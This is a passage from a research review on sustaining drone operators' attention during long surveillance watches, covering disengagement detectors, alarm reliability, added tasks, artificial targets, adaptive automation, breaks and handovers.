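Electrodes on the chest can record each heartbeat, and software uses the recordings to calculate heart rate and heart rate variability, which is how much the time between beats varies. *Operator Engagement During Prolonged Simulated UAV Operation* (Roy, Bovo and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which people's heart rate fell and its variability rose as they disengaged. Breathing, posture, movement and caffeine can also change both measures.

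Maille and colleagues found that variability rose as their monitoring task went on, as expected. But it also rose when alarms became more frequent and fell when they became rarer. If rare alarms make people less vigilant, and lower vigilance raises variability, the opposite should have happened. Participants had to touch the screen to answer each alarm, so the extra movement may partly explain this result.

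Roy and colleagues tested heart, eye and brain signals in conditions closer to a quiet drone watch. Five volunteers each monitored one of ten simulated drones for two hours without a break. A yellow light meant they had to identify a target with a joystick, and a red light meant the drone was low on fuel. Only ten alarms came in the whole session, seven of them for targets. The volunteers reported feeling less engaged by the end, and all said their minds had wandered. Their reaction times did not rise reliably, partly because two volunteers responded faster towards the end.

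Slower responses to targets correlated with fewer fixations and with a lower ratio of slow to fast fluctuations in heart rhythm (r = −0.57 for both). The heart data came from only three people, because one volunteer had sung to stay alert and another's recording had failed. The researchers compared reaction time with 14 measures, so one or more of the apparent relationships could be due to chance. They did not build a classifier, so there is no accuracy figure or test on new people.

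A simple count of eye fixations can also mislead. The volunteers made fewer fixations as the session went on, but the clearest fall was in fixations outside the screen, where they had looked most often. A system that counted all fixations could have flagged the volunteers as inattentive when they were looking away less.

### Brain activity

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the brain's electrical activity. Two frequency bands in the signal, theta (about 4 to 8 hertz) and alpha (about 8 to 12 hertz), often become stronger as people disengage. However, Roy and colleagues cite research that found weaker alpha during mind wandering, and in their own experiment alpha rose after the first 40 minutes and fell after an hour. Sleepiness and closed eyes also affect alpha, and blinks and muscle movements add electrical noise.

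A reliable link between EEG and performance can still be too weak to use. In the reaction-time test by Maille and colleagues, responses were slower when alpha was stronger, but the correlation was only 0.068, so alpha accounted for less than 0.5% of the variation in reaction time.

*Pre-stimulus antero-posterior EEG connectivity predicts performance in a UAV monitoring task* (Senoussi et al., 2017) examined coherence, a measure of how closely the signals at the front and back of the head vary together. Greater coherence at 6 hertz went with faster reactions, and greater coherence at 8 hertz with slower ones. Those frequencies are close together, and the peak of the alpha band differs between people, so a system with the same settings for everyone might misread some operators. The correlation with reaction time also does not show how often a system could correctly judge an operator at a given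 moment, or whether it would work with someone new.

Near-infrared imaging shines light through the scalp to measure changes in blood oxygen near the surface of the brain. These changes lag behind brain activity by several seconds, and blood flow in the scalp can affect the signal. Verdière, Roy and Dehais (2018), in *Detecting Pilot's Engagement Using fNIRS Connectivity Features*, used this method to distinguish automated from manual landings. Their best combination of measures was right 66.9 percent of the time on average (range 57.3 to 80.0 percent). A pilot landing by hand also moves more and looks at different things, so the classifier may have detected those differences as well as engagement.

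### Brief questions

Of these methods, only the probe asks the operator directly about her thoughts. It interrupts her to ask what she was thinking about just before. An answer that her mind was elsewhere indicates disengagement, but she may not have noticed her mind wandering, or may not want to admit it. She may also say she was off task because she was thinking about the next part of the mission.

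Maille and colleagues warn that frequent questions can affect the task itself, and may have done so for Wing's drone pilots. People also tire of answering. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-week stay in a simulated lunar base where even the researchers taking part struggled to regularly complete short reports about their own condition. On a 12-hour shift, occasional questions would probably be more useful for checking whether another sensor works than for catching each lapse.

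### Does a classifier work on someone new?

A squadron would want to know whether it could use a detector on a new operator straight away or would have to calibrate it for each person. Researchers can find this out by training the detector on some people and testing it on others, but not by testing it on unused data from the same people.

*Cross-Subject Cognitive State Assessment for Unmanned System Operators* (2025) reports that an EEG classifier distinguished three mental states in ten people with 98.76 percent accuracy. Despite the title, the researchers divided each participant's data into training and test sets, so they tested the classifier on the same people it was trained on. The result therefore does not support the claim that the method reduces the need for individual calibration. If both sets came from the same session, the classifier could also have learned incidental features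 of that recording, such as how the electrodes fitted that day.

Accuracy was much lower in *EEG-based performance estimation during a realistic drone piloting task*, in which 25 people controlled a drone for two hours. The classifier predicted when they were more likely to miss instructions, with 62.09 percent accuracy. Predicting missed instructions is more directly useful than predicting a mental state, but constantly switching between navigation and searching for targets kept the participants busy, so the experiment does not show how well the method would detect underload.

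*Combining EEG and eye-tracking for cognitive and physiological states monitoring* (Rivas-Vidal, Calvo Cordoba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 studies that recorded both signals. Classifiers were generally more accurate when they used both. But fatigue, high workload and stress produced overlapping signals, so a system might mistake a strained operator for a tired one and make the problem worse by giving her more to do. Only six of the studies tested specialized groups such as military pilots, air traffic controllers or professional drivers, and all the participants in those six were men.

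### How often an alarm would be right

Even an accurate detector can raise many false alarms if operators are usually attentive. In this context, sensitivity (s) is the share of disengaged moments that trigger an alarm, which differs from the d′ of signal detection theory. Specificity (k) is the share of attentive moments that do not trigger one. If operators are disengaged for a share p of the time, then

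share of alarms that are right = sp / [sp + (1 − k)(1 − p)]

The table shows what would happen in 1,000 checks by a detector with 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity.

| Time disengaged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Disengaged moments missed | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 1 | 8% |
| 10% | 90 | 90 | 10 | 50% |
| 44% | 396 | 56 | 44 | 88% |

The last row uses the average share of time that Hart's volunteers were distracted. The detector is equally good in all three rows, but a crew would trust it far more in the last. A manufacturer who tested it on people disengaged half the time would find that 90 percent of its alarms were right, but a squadron could infer little from that about how it would perform with an attentive crew.

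With one check a minute, a 12-hour shift has 720 checks. If the operator were disengaged 10 percent of the time, she would get about 65 false alarms, or one every 11 minutes, and might soon start to ignore the alarms. Specificity would have to rise to 98.9 percent, with sensitivity unchanged, for 90 percent of the alarms to be correct.

Another option is to wait for a second alarm. If the detector's errors were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate from 10 percent to 1 percent and the sensitivity to a continuing lapse from 90 percent to 81 percent. If operators were disengaged 10 percent of the time, 90 percent of these double alarms would be correct. In practice, the errors would often repeat. For example, an operator whose eyelids naturally sit low could trigger one false alarm after another. Waiting for a second alarm also takes time, and the operator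 may have only a minute to act.

The detectors in the more realistic experiments fall well short of 90 percent accuracy. If operators were disengaged 10 percent of the time, a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 56 percent, matching the best accuracy in the experiment by Ficarella and colleagues, would be right in only 12 percent of its alarms. Alarms sounded at random would be right 10 percent of the time.

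### What the system could do next

The consequences of an alarm should depend on how strong the evidence of disengagement is. A gentle vibration barely disturbs an attentive operator, so it may be acceptable even if half the alarms are false. Calling a supervisor or handing the aircraft to another crew disrupts the mission and needs stronger evidence. Roy and colleagues propose a decision method that treats the operator's state as something the system can only estimate. In the example above, the estimated chance of disengagement would rise from 10 percent to 50 percent after one alarm and 90 percent after two, provided that the errors were independent. The system could vibrate at 50 percent and call a supervisor at 90 percent.

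The system could also change the display. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tested a control station that used the operator's gaze together with information about the drones and the mission. A similar system could highlight a warning that the operator had not looked at. It would only need to detect whether her gaze had reached the warning, so it would not have to judge her state of mind. Another option is to give her an additional task.

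At the extreme, the automation could take over from an inattentive operator. Singh, Roy and Chanel observe in *Towards Multi-UAV and Human Interaction Driving System* that people do not always find this acceptable or even desirable. The risk depends on the action. Keeping a drone out of closed airspace while the operator recovers could be sensible, but firing a weapon because she had not responded would remove her judgement when it mattered most. A false alarm could also cause the automation to take control from someone who was watching carefully.

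### Why operators might object

An EEG cap may be bearable for an hour but not for a 12-hour shift. Roy and colleagues also asked their volunteers to move as little as possible, which no crew could do all night. Smaller equipment may help. *Mind the road* (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025) compared a standard 24-channel cap with a less obtrusive 10-channel sensor during two one-hour simulated drives. A camera below the screen is easier to tolerate, but it can lose track of the eyes when the operator turns away.

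Grzeszczuk and colleagues expect some operators to worry that employers will use monitoring results to judge them and remove those who perform badly. They do not report a survey, so it is unclear how common this worry is, but it is reasonable. Heart or brain recordings might also reveal health problems that aircrew would rather keep private.

Grzeszczuk and colleagues recommend introducing monitoring gradually and openly, with the main aim of supporting operators. They also suggest using gaze records to improve workstation layout, which would give operators something in return. These measures might make monitoring more acceptable, but rules on who can see the data, and for how long, would probably matter more, because operators would find it hard to believe that the sensors are only there to help if a commander can read the results.

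If alarms have unpleasant consequences, operators will learn to avoid triggering them. An operator could tap a key every few minutes to satisfy a detector that measures gaps in activity, or glance regularly at the display to satisfy an eye tracker. The records would improve while attention stayed the same. Bainbridge saw the same weakness in written logs. Heart and brain signals are harder to fake, but measuring them requires operators to give up more comfort and privacy.

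An operator can mislead an eye tracker without meaning to by looking at the display while thinking about something else, as Casner and Schooler's monitoring pilots may often have done. Longer fixations might reveal some of these moments, but Ficarella and colleagues found only small average differences over many trials. These differences would rarely be enough to tell from a single pause of a few seconds whether an operator was daydreaming or studying the picture.

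### Tests outside the laboratory

In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) recorded EEG from professional air traffic controllers managing simulated traffic based on real data from Munich. In one of two 45-minute scenarios, automation did most of the controllers' work. The classifier distinguished levels of vigilance with up to 84 percent accuracy, and slightly less with only two electrodes. Needing so few electrodes is promising for comfort, but each scenario was much shorter than a drone crew's shift.

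EEG has also worked to some extent in the air. *EEG up in the air again*, by Neuroelectrics, which sells EEG equipment, describes a test with 22 pilots in real flight. A classifier using the frequencies in the continuous signal distinguished higher from lower workload with about 70 percent accuracy, but one using the brain's responses to individual events did no better than chance. In *Monitoring Pilot's Cognitive Fatigue with Engagement Features*, Dehais, Dupres and colleagues combined EEG with near-infrared imaging in simulated and real flight.

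These flights show that the equipment can record usable signals in a moving, noisy aircraft, and recording in a ground control station should be easier. However, the 22 pilots alternated between flying and monitoring, which differ in movement and in what the pilot looks at. A drone crew needs a detector that can tell an attentive hour of monitoring from an inattentive one when the operator is sitting in the same chair and looking at the same picture. In 2025, Grzeszczuk and colleagues wrote that projects to monitor flight crews and air traffic controllers were still in testing rather than routine use.

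## Adding tasks and alerts to keep operators engaged

A detector can show that an operator has stopped paying attention, but something still has to restore her attention, and it would be better to keep her engaged throughout. Designers have tried five measures, each changing a different part of the job.

| Measure | What it changes | Example on a drone watch |
|---|---|---|
| Timed alerts | When the operator looks | A chime every few minutes |
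| Useful mission work | How much of the mission she does herself | Updating the lost-link route |
| Unrelated secondary task | How busy she is | A puzzle or a game |
| Artificial targets | How often there is something to find | A recorded figure at the door |
| Adaptive automation | Who does the existing work | Steering the camera by hand again |

A chime may make an operator look up, but the video feed will still be unchanging. An added task, such as a puzzle, keeps the operator busy but gives them no reason to watch the feed. Artificial targets make searching the feed more rewarding, but they also put false information on the screen.

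### Chimes at set times

Mkrtchyan and colleagues took their idea from the runner-up in Hart's experiment, who kept interrupting a political debate to look at his display. If these regular checks explained his good score, a sound might prompt other people to check their displays too. Their nine students wore wireless headphones and heard a set of four doorbell-like chimes at programmed times. The number of alerts rose and fell repeatedly over the four hours, regardless of the student's behavior or events in the mission. Each student also did a four-hour session without alerts, and the researchers varied which session came first.

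The alerts did not significantly change the students' scores, how busy they were or how they divided their attention. Scores were, if anything, lower with the alerts. Some students found the chimes confusing because they were already using the display and could not see why they were being alerted.

The alerts had little distraction to reduce, because the students were distracted only 12 percent of the time on average, or about 29 minutes per session. Halving this would have gained 14 minutes of attention, compared with 53 minutes in Hart's experiment, where the figure was 44 percent. A 14-minute gain would be hard to detect with nine people, and it might not affect the score in a mission with only six targets.

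Only one student paid more attention when the alerts became more frequent. He was the most distracted of the nine, spending 31 percent of the session with alerts distracted. He scored above the group's average in that session and below it in the one without alerts, and Mkrtchyan and colleagues take this as a sign that alerts can help distracted people. But his own score was lower with the alerts than without them. The session with alerts was his first, so inexperience may have lowered his score. The link between his attention and the alerts could also be a coincidence, since nine independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold have a 37 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

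Varying the alert rate also lengthens the average wait before someone sees an event that triggers no alert. If an operator looked only when she heard a chime, 12 evenly spaced chimes an hour would give an average delay of 2.5 minutes, but 20 in one hour and 4 in the next would raise it to 4.5 minutes. An uneven rhythm may be harder to ignore, but it would need to be much harder to ignore to make up for the longer delay.

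Mkrtchyan and colleagues suggest that future alerts could depend on how the operator is using the system or on what is happening in the mission. An alert tied to the mission would give the operator a better reason to respond, because she would often find something new when she looked.

### A second task for soldiers in a drone simulator

In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (2020), Kelley, Hayes and colleagues tested an added task and bright light on 22 US Army soldiers who were not specifically drone operators. The soldiers sat in a simulator for the Army's Gray Eagle and Shadow drones but did their main task on a tablet, which showed a map with symbols for friendly and enemy units. They pressed one key when a symbol changed and another when an enemy appeared. The four-hour mission had two hours with 4 events a minute and two hours with 19, in either order,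 separated by a 15-minute break.

On the first day, everyone did the mission without any countermeasure. At the slower pace, the soldiers were correct about 92 percent of the time in the first 15 minutes, 88 percent in the next 15 and roughly 80 percent after that. At the faster pace, they averaged about 91 percent, with no significant decline.

The slow pace may have caused the loss, but the evidence is weak. A combined analysis of both paces found no significant effects on accuracy, and the decline at the slower pace was only just significant. On the second day, accuracy also fell at the faster pace.

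Reaction times for the two paces combined rose from 1.04 seconds in the first 15 minutes to 1.21 in the second and 1.28 in the third. Kelley and colleagues write that the soldiers responded more slowly at the slower pace, but the averages they print are 1.05 seconds at the slower pace and 1.45 at the faster one. Either the statement or the averages must be wrong, so it is unclear from their report which pace slowed people more.

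On the second day, the researchers divided the soldiers into three groups. A control group repeated the mission unchanged. A second group also had to keep the drone's camera on a target by hand throughout. The third group wore a visor with a bright blue-green light for five minutes before the mission and again during the break. After technical faults spoiled two people's data, one group had ten members and the others had five each.

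Neither measure had a clear effect. At the slower pace, accuracy in the control group seemed to fall steadily. Accuracy in the group with the camera task fell similarly but improved in the last 15 minutes, while accuracy in the group with the light fell for an hour and then recovered. The overall pattern differed significantly between the groups, but no individual comparison remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. They found no effect on reaction times or on accuracy at the faster pace.

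COVID-19 delays kept the sample small, and Kelley and colleagues call the results inconclusive. A comparison of five people with ten can reliably detect only a difference of more than one and a half standard deviations, so even a large benefit could have gone unnoticed.

During the experiment, a sound also prompted the soldiers every two minutes to rate their workload from 1 to 5. This added a task, though it wasn't intended as a remedy. They heard about 60 prompts during the two slower hours, and their accuracy still fell. Because every group heard the prompts, the experiment can't show whether accuracy would have fallen further without them.

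The soldiers tended to give the same workload rating throughout, so Kelley and colleagues left the ratings out of their analysis. The soldiers' workload may have felt constant, or they may have stopped thinking about the question, making their ratings as automatic as the written logs that Bainbridge criticized.

Even the slower pace involved far more events than watching a house would, at 4 a minute, or 480 in two hours. The faster pace had almost five times as many, but the soldiers rated their workload only slightly higher. On a longer questionnaire on the first day, they rated it 47 out of 100, compared with 40 at the slower pace. Giving operators more to respond to may therefore do little to change how demanding they find the watch.

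Research on entertainment during a watch is no more conclusive. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, reviewed remedies ranging from chewing gum to video games and found contradictory results, which they attribute partly to differences in how researchers ran the experiments. Studies have found that people who play action games do better on attention tests, but the reviewers doubt that games are a practical remedy because they may distract from the job. Music leaves the eyes free, and in one experiment in the review, it increased the share of targets people detected. But a Reaper crew also has to hear the radio and intercom, and music could drown out a call.

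### Artificial targets in baggage screening

The best evidence on artificial targets comes from airports, where security officers search X-ray images of bags for weapons that are almost never there. Airports project pictures of artificial weapons onto about 1 to 4 percent of the images (Buser, 2023, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*). A message tells the screener when they have found an artificial weapon, missed one or raised an alarm when the system had not inserted one (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

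Airports do this because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

Buser and two colleagues tested 71 professional screeners in two one-hour sessions. Half of the images contained a weapon in one session, and one in eight did in the other. When weapons were common, the screeners found more of them but also raised more false alarms, which suggests that they needed less evidence before reporting one. They took about 20 minutes to adjust fully, even though the researchers had told them how common the weapons would be. Telling a drone crew to expect more targets may therefore have less effect than letting them find some.

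The usual measure of sensitivity, d′, can be misleading here because it assumes that the evidence varies equally with and without a target. Buser found that it varied more when a weapon was present and recommends a measure that allows for this:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s z(F)]

H and F are again the hit and false-alarm rates, and s is the spread of the evidence without a target divided by its spread with a target. Buser estimated s at 0.65.

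Suppose that artificial targets make a sensor operator more willing to report people, so that her hits rise from 80 to 89 percent and her false alarms from 3 to 10 percent. With s at 0.65, d_a is about 2.4 in both cases, so her ability to tell people from other movements has not changed. But d′ would fall from 2.72 to 2.51, and anyone relying on it would wrongly conclude that she had become worse at it. If 10 people and 1,000 other movements passed the camera, she would catch about one more person and raise 70 more false alarms. That might be acceptable if each false alarm only meant a few seconds of zooming in, but much less so if her reports could lead to an attack.

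Artificial targets can also reveal lapses of attention without a sensor on the operator's body. Suppose an operator is disengaged 10 percent of the time and misses every artificial target shown then, but misses only 15 percent of them when she is attentive. If she misses one, there is a 43 percent chance that she was disengaged, in which case the message about the miss would reach her when she may need it most.

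Over a longer period, artificial targets make it possible to measure a crew's hit rate, because one real target per shift is too few. Buser analysed four years of data from one airport and found that screeners who detected more artificial weapons also did better in 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. The screeners caught 79.5 percent of the items in these tests but a higher share of the artificial ones, so the artificial hit rate is better for ranking people than for predicting how many real items they will find.

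Each screener needed to see about 100 artificial weapons for their hit rate to reach a reliability of 0.7, where 1 would mean a perfectly consistent ranking. Buser recommends at least 0.8 if the results have consequences for the screener, such as compulsory training. According to the standard formula, which fitted the airport's data well, the number needed is

n = 100 × (0.8 / 0.2) ÷ (0.7 / 0.3)

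or about 171. At four artificial targets a shift, a drone operator would need 43 shifts to reach it. The airport also needed more of them as time went on, because screeners came to find most of the artificial weapons and their scores became harder to tell apart. Buser recommends replacing some of the pictures regularly, for example 10 percent a year.

Realism is a bigger problem. Buser cites a study in which a third of the artificial images looked unrealistic, so screeners could have found them by spotting flaws. CREST, a British centre for security research, warns that targets unlike the real ones are counterproductive because they give people more kinds of things to look for. A walking figure added to live video would also need the right shadow, pace and blur, so it is probably harder to fake than a knife in a still image.

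Adding artificial figures to a drone feed could also make the operator miss a real person leaving the house while dealing with a false one. Baggage screeners don't have this problem with artificial weapons, because a bag can wait. The drone crew would also need to know that a figure was false before anyone acted on it.

Short bursts of practice could avoid much of this. CREST reports that bursts of several artificial targets, separated by longer gaps, work just as well as targets inserted at random. In experiments described in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a brief block with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report a target, and this lasted when targets became rare again. One crew member could do such a block on recorded video while the other watched the live feed.

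The same review describes an experiment that used false feedback, telling people they had missed targets that were never there. This also improved detection, but deceiving an armed crew into expecting more targets would be dangerous, and the crew would have good reason to distrust the system if they found out.

Artificial targets have not worked everywhere. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each image. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes people's tendency to miss rare targets as difficult to reduce.

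### Handing work back to the operator

Adaptive automation adjusts how much work the system does based on the state of the operator or the task. To counter underload, the system returns some tasks to the operator when she seems disengaged and takes them over again once she is alert.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, tested adaptive automation with 14 professional Italian air traffic controllers. Each managed simulated traffic at Munich airport in two 45-minute sessions. In one session, automation handled almost everything throughout. In the other, the system could change the level of automation every five minutes, based on a vigilance score calculated from the controller's EEG.

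When the score was low, the controllers had to accept aircraft into their sector themselves and resolve possible conflicts by hand. The system also enlarged the sector, asked them questions about the traffic and highlighted any aircraft they had not looked at for some time.

With adaptive automation, the controllers spent 39 percent of the session in the low-vigilance state, compared with 60 percent without it. Between the first and last five minutes, their vigilance score fell by 21.4 percent instead of 49.9 percent. They also looked at new aircraft after about 4 seconds instead of 5 in their low-vigilance periods. They reported slightly higher workload and less mind wandering, but neither difference was significant.

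The main evidence that the system worked is the EEG score it was designed to raise. The researchers calibrated this score on a 15-minute run. They assumed that controllers were alert in the first five minutes, when they had to answer two questions, and less alert in the last five. The score may therefore partly reflect how active a controller was, and working by hand could raise it without making anyone better at spotting a conflict.

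The eye-tracking result is more independent, but highlighting neglected aircraft could have shortened the longest delays. The system also made so many changes at once that the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

Di Flumeri and colleagues did not measure performance, explaining that controllers have nothing to do by hand when automation is in full control. They could have staged the same conflict near the end of both sessions and timed how long the controllers took to notice it. They acknowledge that they needed a comparison in which the system handed work back at random times. If random handovers worked equally well, a simple timer could replace the EEG equipment. Four of the ten authors worked for the company BrainSigns and had patented a related method for estimating mental states, so an independent test would be especially valuable.

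*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* tested the opposite approach, a system that gave 12 student controllers more help when their workload was high. The system reduced their workload in demanding periods and mostly stayed off in quieter ones. A system that both added tasks when workload was low and gave help when it was high could misclassify a drone operator's workload, because a quiet watch can still take considerable effort. If it treated her effort as overload, it would take away what little work she had.

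According to the review *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*, controllers performed better in some studies when adaptive automation was on. None of this work shows whether that improvement would hold in the tenth hour of a drone watch.

Handing work back to the operator lets her practise skills she may need in an emergency, which chimes and puzzles do not. It also doesn't require a very accurate detector of inattention, because a false alarm would only give an attentive operator some manual work. The system should choose work in which mistakes are easy to correct, since the operator may have been thinking about something else until that moment. Steering the camera, for example, would usually be safer than flying the aircraft near closed airspace.

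### When extra work helps and when it gets in the way

Supporters of added work point out that idle people find something to do. Hart's volunteers and the students in the alert experiment all did far more than the system required. An operator with nothing to do therefore won't necessarily watch, and the work she invents may do harm. In Hart's experiment, people who intervened more had slightly worse tracking. The supporters conclude that designers should provide useful work instead. The experiment by Parsons and colleagues gives this view some support, since detections held steady when people could destroy the threats they found.

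The case for added tasks is strongest for changes that happen slowly and do not go away, such as worsening weather, falling fuel or an outdated lost-link route. Extra tasks can make the operator check for these problems directly. If she has to scan the weather every ten minutes, she will find a lasting change after five minutes on average and ten at most. The Predator crew that flew into cloud went almost 40 minutes between scans while they had little else to do. A regular, useful task could therefore help even if it did not relieve boredom.

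Critics object that added work competes with the watch itself, and this matters most for brief, silent events. Suppose an operator alternates between a seconds on another task and b seconds watching the door, and someone is visible for d seconds. If d is shorter than a, the chance that the whole event falls while she is looking away is

(a − d) / (a + b)

If an operator alternates between 30 seconds of watching and 30 seconds on an added task, she has no chance of seeing one in three of the people who are visible for 10 seconds. Even if the task made her watching perfect, she would notice only 67 percent of them, so the task could not help an operator who would notice 70 percent by watching continuously. With 15 seconds on the task and 45 seconds watching, she would miss only 8 percent by looking away. The task would then help if it raised her detection rate while watching from 70 percent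 to more than 76 percent. No experiment has shown an improvement of that kind in long drone watches.

Critics also warn that operators may interfere with automation that works better alone, or that the new task may become as dull as the old one. Interference is mainly a risk when the added task lets operators change what the automation is doing. To limit it, a system could let them check a route for errors but not reorder the whole search. Dullness is harder to prevent. The soldiers' unchanging workload ratings suggest that even a question every two minutes can become routine.

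A different approach is to let operators read or talk and rely on alarms to regain their attention. Hart's runner-up is the usual example, but most events in that mission came with an alert and left plenty of time to respond. Allowing distraction makes most sense for events that a machine can reliably detect, such as a lost link or low oil pressure. The alarm must also be hard to miss, unlike the silent messages that the Northwest pilots overlooked. The operator also needs time to catch up on the mission, so an alarm may come too late if she has only a minute to act.

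When the crew is waiting for a particular person to walk out of a house, none of these conditions is met unless software can reliably recognize that person. Without such software, it would be safer to give extra work only to the crew member who isn't watching the door. The pilot could check the weather and update the lost-link route while the sensor operator watched, and the sensor operator could do other useful work while the pilot took over the watch. None of these experiments tested that arrangement.

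## Watch length, breaks, handovers and choice of operators

Taking turns watching a door helps a pilot and a sensor operator only if time away from the video restores their attention and the one coming back can catch up quickly. Experiments provide fairly good evidence on whether breaks restore attention, at least for short watches. Most of the evidence on catching up comes from air traffic control.

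### What a short break restores

In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) had 521 students watch small ovals appear on a screen, one every 1.2 seconds. They had to press a key when an oval was 25 millimetres from the centre instead of the usual 20. After three and a half minutes, some carried on while others did something else for just under two minutes. Students who rested saw a countdown, so they did not have to watch for the restart. In the table, a sensitivity of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination.

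| Middle activity | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after | Change in response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.860 | 0.913 | 12 ms faster |
| Remembering letters | 0.859 | 0.882 | 4 ms slower |
| Watching for a rare letter | 0.867 | 0.871 | 25 ms slower |
| Remembering positions of dots | 0.863 | 0.853 | 18 ms slower |
| No interruption | 0.874 | 0.831 | 41 ms slower |

Sensitivity rose significantly only among the students who rested, and fell significantly only among those who had no interruption. It had averaged 0.900 at the start of the session, so rest seems to have restored it completely. Speed recovered much less. The students had slowed by about 50 milliseconds before the interruption, and those who rested regained about a quarter of that.

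Helton and Russell favour the depletion account, in which watching uses up particular mental resources. They predicted that rest would help most and continuing to watch would help least. They expected remembering letters to come second because it needs neither spatial memory nor sustained watching. Only 2 of the 120 possible orders fit this prediction, and the results for sensitivity and for speed each matched one of them. They put the chance of such a match at 1.7 percent if the order were random.

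That figure makes the evidence for depletion look stronger than it is, because boredom theories also predict that people who never stop will do worst. With rest ranked first and continuous work last, the other three conditions can fall in only six orders, and two of those fit depletion. The finding that people did better after rest than after the memory tasks is stronger evidence, because resting meant watching a countdown, which is hardly more interesting than a memory test.

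Ralph, Onderwater and colleagues (2016), in *Disrupting monotony while increasing demand*, found a result that fits the boredom theories better. Halfway through the watch, some participants switched to a different visual and spatial task, which people rated as more demanding than the watch but less boring. Switching tasks and resting both reduced the slowing of responses, but accuracy was the same in all groups, including the one that kept watch throughout.

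In *The impact of breaks on sustained attention* (Rees, Wiggins and colleagues, 2017), 87 students controlled simulated trains for two 20-minute periods. All five types of break between the periods led to better performance than no break. According to Florida Tech's summary, the breaks lasted five minutes, and performance did not differ significantly between activities such as sitting in silence and watching music videos. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed such differences. Pictures of nature may not add much either, since *An adjustable wave model for attention restoration* cites a review of five vigilance experiments that found no clear advantage for them.

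In *Short Interventions During Sustained Attention Tasks Preserve Performance Without Reducing Mind-Wandering*, Chen, Stocco and Yamasaki gave 45 students a three-minute landscape film, a different task or no break. Only the group without a break became significantly less accurate. Students who switched tasks maintained their accuracy better than that group, but the film group's advantage over it could be due to chance. Off-task thoughts increased in all three groups. A break may therefore help people respond correctly without stopping their minds from wandering.

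Rest still seems the safest way for a drone crew to spend a break. In an earlier experiment by Helton and Russell with 266 students, people who switched to watching for a rare letter lost as much sensitivity as those who carried on with the original task. An operator who spends a break monitoring another video feed may therefore gain little from the break.

### How long the benefit lasts

Researchers in Singapore had 71 people listen for slightly altered tones in three 15-minute periods, separated by breaks of 1, 5 or 10 minutes. People responded faster after a break, and the 10-minute break helped most, but they also slowed down more quickly after it. On average, they were back to their pre-break speed after five to seven minutes, whatever the length of the break. This estimate is rough, because individuals varied greatly and the calculation assumed that they slowed at a steady rate.

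Later breaks may also help less. In *Effects of breaks and goal switches on the vigilance decrement* (Ross, Russell and Helton, 2014), people judged the lengths of lines. The first rest reversed the decline in sensitivity, but the second did not.

These experiments lasted about an hour at most, and signals were frequent. The students in Helton and Russell's study saw about nine a minute. The results support giving operators regular breaks, but they cannot show how many more people an operator would notice because of breaks when watching a door where one person appears per night.

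Caffeine is easier to arrange, because the operator can stay at the screen. Al-Shargie and colleagues describe an experiment using Mackworth's clock and a reaction-time test, in which a weak electric current through the scalp improved vigilance at least as much as caffeine. That comparison does not show how much caffeine helps compared with taking nothing. Caffeine may make a sleepy operator more alert, but it does not make the picture any less dull, and a cup at four in the morning could make it harder for her to sleep after the shift.

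### What a handover can lose

Every break on a continuous watch requires someone else to take over. *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control* (Tvaryanas, 2006) reviews the risks of transferring control of a drone. Tvaryanas found no human-factors studies of such transfers, so he relied largely on research on air traffic controllers.

In a 1959 experiment by Kidd and Kinkade, controllers performed markedly worse in the first five minutes after taking over. The drop was about half as large if they had first shared control with the outgoing controller, or had watched and listened in. The Air Force's rule that Reaper crew members change over one at a time, after a briefing, may help similarly. But a briefing covers only what the outgoing operator thinks to mention, and the newcomer still has to pass it on clearly. The newcomer did not do so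 before the Predator flew into cloud in 2015.

Tvaryanas also cites a study in which controllers' errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes after they took over, and nearly half came within 30 minutes. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how long the controllers worked. If every stint lasted an hour, a constant error rate would put half of the errors in the first 30 minutes. If stints varied in length, errors would also seem to cluster at the start, because some stints would end before the later periods. Predator mishaps involving operator error were also more common early in the duty period, which suggests a handover effect but does not prove one.

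Transferring an aircraft between control stations is also risky, because the receiving station may have the wrong settings. Tvaryanas reports that this has caused mishaps. He nevertheless suggests that specialist teams could take control of damaged aircraft, since they would have practised rare emergencies far more than an ordinary crew. This could work for a fault that develops over half an hour, but if there were only a minute to act, the specialists would probably spend most of it finding out what had happened.

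Frequent changes could also disrupt teamwork. In a simulated drone task, three-person teams generally needed four 40-minute missions to reach their best performance. They must have spent some of that time learning the task, but the finding is still a reason to swap people within a familiar crew before bringing in strangers. In another study, Army drone operators preferred longer rotations because they felt they understood the situation better.

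### Two rosters for an eight-hour mission

Suppose two sensor operators must keep one camera on a house from 22:00 to 06:00. Each could watch for a single four-hour stretch, or both could stay on duty all night and swap every hour.

| | Four-hour watches | Hourly swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Longest unbroken watch | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Handovers during the mission | 1 | 7 |
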